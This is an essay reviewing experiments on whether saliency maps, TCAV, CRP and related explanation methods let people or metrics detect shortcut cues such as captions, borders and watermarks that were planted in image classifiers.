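### Captions on cabs and cucumbers

Kim and colleagues tested TCAV, which measures how a class score responds to a concept the user supplies. They used photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written on them, and trained four networks with different levels of noise in the captions. At 0 per cent noise, every photograph of a cab had the word "cab" at the bottom. At 30 per cent, each photograph had a 30 per cent chance of having a random word, such as "rabbit", instead of its correct caption.

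Each network was tested on photographs without captions to find out what it relied on. High accuracy was taken to mean that the network used the picture more than the caption. By this measure, all four networks recognised cabs mainly from the picture. For cucumbers, some relied more on the picture and others more on the caption.

TCAV's results closely matched these findings. To represent the caption concept, Kim and colleagues used images that kept the caption but shuffled all the other pixels. For the picture concept, they used photographs of the class. The picture concept had a high TCAV score for cabs in every network. For cucumbers, its score rose with the noise, as did accuracy on photographs without captions.

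They then asked 50 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, to answer the same question using saliency maps from Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. Each person saw maps for one network, trained with either 0 or 100 per cent noise. After looking at four images and their maps, participants rated the importance of the picture and the caption from 1 to 10, and their own confidence from 1 to 5.

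People using the maps correctly identified which concept mattered more only 52 per cent of the time, barely above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. In more than half of the conditions, they either saw no significant difference between the concepts or rated the wrong one higher. With the cab maps from the network trained on perfect captions, for example, they wrongly thought the caption mattered more. They were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. The two types of map never both led people to the right answer in the same condition.

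This is strong evidence against those maps, but it doesn't show that people would do better with TCAV, because the participants didn't see TCAV's results. Kim and colleagues instead compared TCAV's scores directly with a measure of how much each network relied on captions, based on its accuracy without them. This measure has a weakness, because a network that is accurate without captions may still use them when they are present. Putting "cucumber" on photographs of cabs would have tested this.

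### A black border

Achtibat and colleagues did show people explanations from their own method, CRP, which makes a separate map for each hidden unit and adds reference images. They fine-tuned two VGG-16 networks on ImageNet, one of which learned to use a thick black border around the image. Participants saw explanations for images with the border and were asked, yes or no, whether the border had affected the prediction. The study tested five methods, each with a separate group of 25 people, also from Mechanical Turk.

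| Method | Correct when the border mattered | Correct when it didn't | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRP with reference images | 89.1% | 72.6% | 80.9% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% | 63.8% |
| Integrated Gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% | 51.7% |

*Results from the study by Achtibat and colleagues. The last column is the mean of the other two.*

People who used Grad-CAM usually noticed when the border mattered, but they also blamed it in 47 per cent of cases where it didn't. The Integrated Gradients group answered "yes" about half the time for both networks, so the maps gave almost no help, as in the caption study. Yet this group reported the highest confidence, at about 77 per cent, just ahead of the CRP group at 76. Participants rated the fine-grained maps from Integrated Gradients and LRP as the clearest and CRP's explanations as the least clear, so asking people which explanation they prefer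 would have led to the wrong choice.

CRP's lead in accuracy over each of the other methods was statistically significant. Achtibat and colleagues write that they chose groups of 25 so that the differences would become significant. That is normal if they calculated the group size in advance, but the test would be too lenient if they kept adding people until the differences were significant. The lead over Grad-CAM is large enough that how they chose the group size probably doesn't matter much for that comparison.

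A more serious limitation is that participants knew about the border and only had to check whether an explanation pointed to it. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that this may have affected the results. The border also lies entirely outside the object, so location alone is enough to identify it. The researchers were also testing their own method, and they gave the CRP group more material than the others. Reference images full of borders may have helped more than the separate maps did, but no group saw only one of the two.

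### Cues that are present and cues that are missing

Zhou and colleagues used a metric instead of participants. They trained ResNet-34 networks from scratch to distinguish pairs of similar birds, such as two species of tern, after replacing the labels with coin tosses. Images with one of the two labels then received a watermark, a blur, extra noise, or a change in brightness or hue. Of 100 networks, 70 reached more than 95 per cent accuracy. For these, the researchers calculated the share of each saliency map that fell in the altered region $F$:

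$$\text{Attr}(F) = \frac{\sum_{i \in F} |s_i|}{\sum_{i} |s_i|}$$

where $s_i$ is the score of pixel $i$. Since almost all of the useful information is in that region, the share should be close to 1.

None of the five methods did this consistently. The best was SHAP, which approximates Shapley values. On average, it placed 69 per cent of its scores in regions that covered 40 per cent of the image, compared with 40 per cent for a random map. It was most reliable for watermarks. The share of SHAP's scores in the watermarked region rose as networks became more accurate during training and so relied more on the watermark. Most other combinations of method and cue showed only a weak or noisy trend.

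The maps often revealed the presence of a watermark better than its absence. If only one class has watermarks, a missing watermark is as informative as a visible one, so the maps for both classes should highlight the watermark's location. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the network detects the watermark and predicts the other class by default when there is none. LIME and similar methods have an additional problem because they work by hiding parts of the image and recording the effect, which can cover a watermark but can't easily create one.

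If a network rejects a photograph of a safe because the photo has no watermark, its saliency map might highlight the door and the dial. A reader could then reasonably conclude that the network had misjudged those parts.

SHAP also found large watermarks more easily than small ones, even though the network relied on both. It therefore works best on the watermarks that people are most likely to spot without help. For the other combinations of method and cue, visibility made no consistent difference.

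In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues let the birds carry some information too. If $r$ is 0.8, a network can reach an accuracy of at most 0.8 without the cue, compared with 0.5 by guessing and 1 with the cue. Adding the cue first improves accuracy by 0.5, and adding it after the bird improves it by at least 0.2. The Shapley value is the average of these two gains, so it is at least 0.35, or 70 per cent of the total improvement of 0.5. In general, if the classifier is perfect, the cue should receive a share of at least $1.5 - r$. SHAP is meant to approximate Shapley values. Its share for the watermark fell as $r$ rose, as expected, but its shares for the other cues did not follow this pattern.

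The main experiment cannot measure false alarms, because every network in it relies on the cue. Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers train a model that is certain to use a known cue, and check that their chosen method finds it, before analysing a real model. Developers could also train a second model that ignores the cue, to check for false alarms.

### When nobody mentions the cue

In practice, an engineer who receives a trained model doesn't know which cue to look for. Adebayo and colleagues designed their study around this situation. They used X-rays of hands, which the model sorted into five age groups, X-rays of knees, which it graded for arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. The planted cues were a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pattern of vertical stripes, and a blurred background. Each cue appeared with only one class.

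They compared saliency maps using the structural similarity index (SSIM) and treated values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. One measure compares the map from a model that uses the cue with an ideal map that marks only the cue. Another compares a normal model's map with the same ideal map, and these two should not look alike.

| Method | Hands: uses tag | Hands: normal | Knees: uses tag | Knees: normal | Dogs: uses tag | Dogs: normal |
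|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

*Similarity to an ideal map of the tag, from Adebayo and colleagues.*

The maps marked the tag when the model used it, but also when the model didn't. For the dogs, the normal model's gradient map looked slightly more like a map of the tag than the other model's did. Guided Backpropagation scored highest in both situations, as expected from a method whose maps follow edges, since a printed tag has sharp edges whether or not the model uses it.

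The blurred background was much harder to find. For models that relied on it, similarity to the ideal map was only 0.13 to 0.35. (The paper's appendix also gives values of 0.49 to 0.92 for what appears to be the same comparison on the hand X-rays, so these figures are less certain than those for the tag.)

A third measure covers the case where the user has only ordinary images without the cue. It compares the two models' maps for those images, and a high similarity means that the user couldn't detect the cue from the maps. In the experiment with hands and the tag, the similarity was 0.75 for Guided Backpropagation but only 0.35 to 0.39 for the other three methods. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods revealed the tag, but by their own scale the similarity was weak for three of the four, so the maps differed. Without a comparison between two normal models with different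 starting weights, it isn't clear whether the tag caused the difference. Even if it did, the difference would be of little use to the engineer, who has only one of the models and only images without the tag.

#### Concept activation

TCAV also did poorly. On the hand X-rays, Adebayo and colleagues gave it the planted cues and six concepts that a radiologist would use, such as the wrist and the finger joints. TCAV distinguished models that relied on the tag or the stripes from normal ones when they tested those cues, but not when they looked only at the six medical concepts. It failed to detect the blur even with blurred images as the concept.

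TCAV unsurprisingly missed a cue that nobody had used it to test for. Its failure on blur is more informative because it shows that supplying the right concept may not be enough. However, Adebayo and colleagues found TCAV less prone to false alarms than saliency maps.

They also tried ACE, which discovers concepts without a predefined list by dividing images into segments and grouping similar ones. ACE can't identify the tag as a concept unless the tag becomes a segment of its own, and the segmentation step isolated it in only 25 per cent of the examples. That step was also ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

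#### What users concluded

Adebayo and colleagues then recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier for deployment, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some saw SmoothGrad maps, others TCAV scores, and others the training images that most influenced a prediction. A control group saw only predictions. The researchers told one set of participants about possible cues but not the other.

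| Explanation | Uninformed: normal model | Uninformed: model uses cue | Informed: normal model | Informed: model uses cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

*Median recommendations in the study by Adebayo and colleagues.*

No uninformed group rejected the defective model. Among the informed groups, only the one with TCAV did, giving it a median rating of 2. Knowing about the cue was therefore not enough for people to reject the model, even with SmoothGrad maps.

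Among uninformed participants, those given SmoothGrad or TCAV gave the defective model a median rating one point lower than the normal one, so the explanations may have made them more cautious. The evidence for TCAV's advantage is weaker than the headline result suggests. Informed TCAV and SmoothGrad users both lowered their median rating by one point for the defective model, but TCAV users had rated the normal model lower than SmoothGrad users had. One-point differences may not mean much, because the informed control group, which had no explanations, rated the defective model one point higher than the normal one.

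### Differences that only a classifier notices

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) reply in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that explanations contain more information about unknown cues than these results suggest. They object that the earlier study measured different types of explanation in different units, so its numbers can't show which type is better. In their toy example, a saliency map of pure noise scored 0.965 on the known-cue measure, compared with 1.000 for an ideal map.

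That example may exaggerate the problem. Adebayo and colleagues measured a similarity of almost zero between two images of random noise. The scaling of the maps could explain the difference, because if the values in both maps are tiny, the small constant in SSIM's formula dominates and pushes the result towards 1. Still, a measure that depends so heavily on scaling is hard to interpret.

Their alternative replaces the human user with a classifier:

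1. Train 100 models that rely on a cue and 100 that don't, each with different starting weights.
2. Generate explanations from 70 models of each kind.
3. Train a classifier to tell from an explanation which kind of model produced it.
4. Test the classifier on explanations of new images from the remaining 60 models. Its accuracy is the Explainer Divergence Score.

A score of 0.5 means the classifier found nothing useful. Cardozo and colleagues originally wanted to use the classifier's loss, which for an ideal classifier would be $1 - D$ bits. Here $D$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of explanations, which is 0 if they have the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap. Real classifiers rarely came close enough to the ideal, so the team used accuracy instead.

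The experiments tested three explanation methods. One was Integrated Gradients, another selects influential training images, and the third, Concept Model Extraction, reads concepts from a network's hidden activations. The images came from two collections of computer-generated shapes, dSprites and 3dshapes. The planted cues were a small square in the corner, a vertical stripe, and noise over the whole picture.

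| Images | Cue | Integrated Gradients | Influential images | Concept extraction | Integrated Gradients, unaffected images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Square | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| dSprites | Stripe | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| dSprites | Noise | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| 3dshapes | Square | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 3dshapes | Stripe | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| 3dshapes | Noise | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.98 |

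*Explainer Divergence Scores from Cardozo and colleagues, rounded. The last column covers images that don't contain the cue and don't belong to the class it predicts.*

The last column is the most surprising. On 3dshapes, the classifier could almost always use saliency maps of images unrelated to a cue to identify a model that relied on that cue. Cardozo and colleagues report that a person would see no obvious sign of this reliance in those maps. Concept extraction had the lowest score in five of the six tests. One likely reason is that it produces only a few numbers per image, which leaves less room for hidden differences.

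These scores and the user study measure different things. The classifier learned from 140 models whose reliance on this cue was already known, but an engineer with one suspicious model has no such training set. The classifier also may not have detected the cue itself. Training on altered images may change a network in other ways that could leave a recognisable pattern in every map. A near-perfect score on unaffected images fits this explanation. To test it, one could train the classifier on models that use a square and see whether it recognises models that use a stripe.

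### Models that see through a watermark

The closest recent counterpart to these studies is an experiment by Clark and colleagues. Saliency maps highlighted a watermark about equally whether it had been informative or useless in training. The result was the same when they varied the watermark's position.

This doesn't contradict the Explainer Divergence Scores, because Clark and colleagues reduced each map to one number, whereas the classifier received the whole map. The maps may well contain subtle differences between models even if the watermark looks equally bright in all of them, but a person is much more likely to notice the watermark than those differences.

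They also compared the maps with an edge detector, whose output in the watermarked area rose when a watermark was present, much as the saliency scores did. In their second experiment, which changed the brightness of whole pictures, four of the five methods gave lightness more importance in brighter pictures, regardless of how the network had been trained. Deconvolution, an older relative of Guided Backpropagation, gave lightness extra importance in both darkened and brightened pictures but, as a saliency method should, only for networks that had learned to use brightness as a cue.

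Clark and colleagues raise a further difficulty, which is that a network may have a good reason to use an uninformative watermark. Suppose one pixel contains the animal's fur plus the watermark, $x_1 = a + w$, and a neighbouring pixel contains only the watermark, $x_2 = w$. The second pixel says nothing about the animal, but a network can use it to recover the fur:

$$x_1 - x_2 = (a + w) - w = a$$

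A gradient map gives both pixels the same importance. The map correctly shows that the network uses the watermark, but a reader would be wrong to conclude that the network had learned a shortcut. Statisticians call an input like this watermark a suppressor, and removing the network's access to it could make the network perform worse.

Suppression alone can't explain the results on the cats and dogs, since networks that had never seen a watermark in training highlighted it the most. But suppression makes it harder to define a false alarm when a cue overlaps the object. A watermark across the door of a safe partly hides the door, so even a network that recognises safes only by their doors might need to detect the watermark.

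### Known, visible and separate cues

The studies differ in how much help the user or metric received, and in how easy the cue was to locate.

| Study | Cue | Known to the user or metric? | Easy to see? | Apart from the object? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Caption | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
| Achtibat and colleagues | Black border | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Zhou and colleagues | Watermark, blur, noise, brightness, hue | Yes | Varied | Varied |
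| Adebayo and colleagues | Tag, stripes | Both cases tested | Yes | Confined to one region |
| Adebayo and colleagues | Background blur | Both cases tested | No | Yes |
| Cardozo and colleagues | Square, stripe, noise | Classifier trained on it | Varied | Not the noise |
| Clark and colleagues | Watermark | Yes | Yes | Not always |

People did best with CRP, under the easiest combination of conditions. They knew the cue, could see it plainly and didn't have to separate it from the object. These conditions don't fully explain the result, though, because people using Integrated Gradients did little better than chance on the same task. Knowing the cue wasn't enough for the people who read captions either.

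How visible a cue is affects whether an explanation reveals it, even when the cue is already known. Saliency maps and TCAV could both find a known tag, but both had trouble with a known blur, even though the blur was confined to the background. When a method correctly highlights the background, the reader still has to work out that the blur matters rather than the scenery.

None of these studies asked people to find an unknown cue that overlaps the object, as in the safe example. The two training sets that Clark and colleagues built would be a good starting point. Researchers could move the watermark onto the animals, train one network with watermarks mostly on dogs and another with watermarks on both classes equally, and show people explanations without mentioning watermarks. With CRP, the reference images for a unit that detects lettering might reveal the cue even if the unit's map covered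 the same fur as other units' maps. But people would first have to pick that unit out of several hundred, and then decide whether the network was using the letters to recognise dogs or detecting them in order to discount them.
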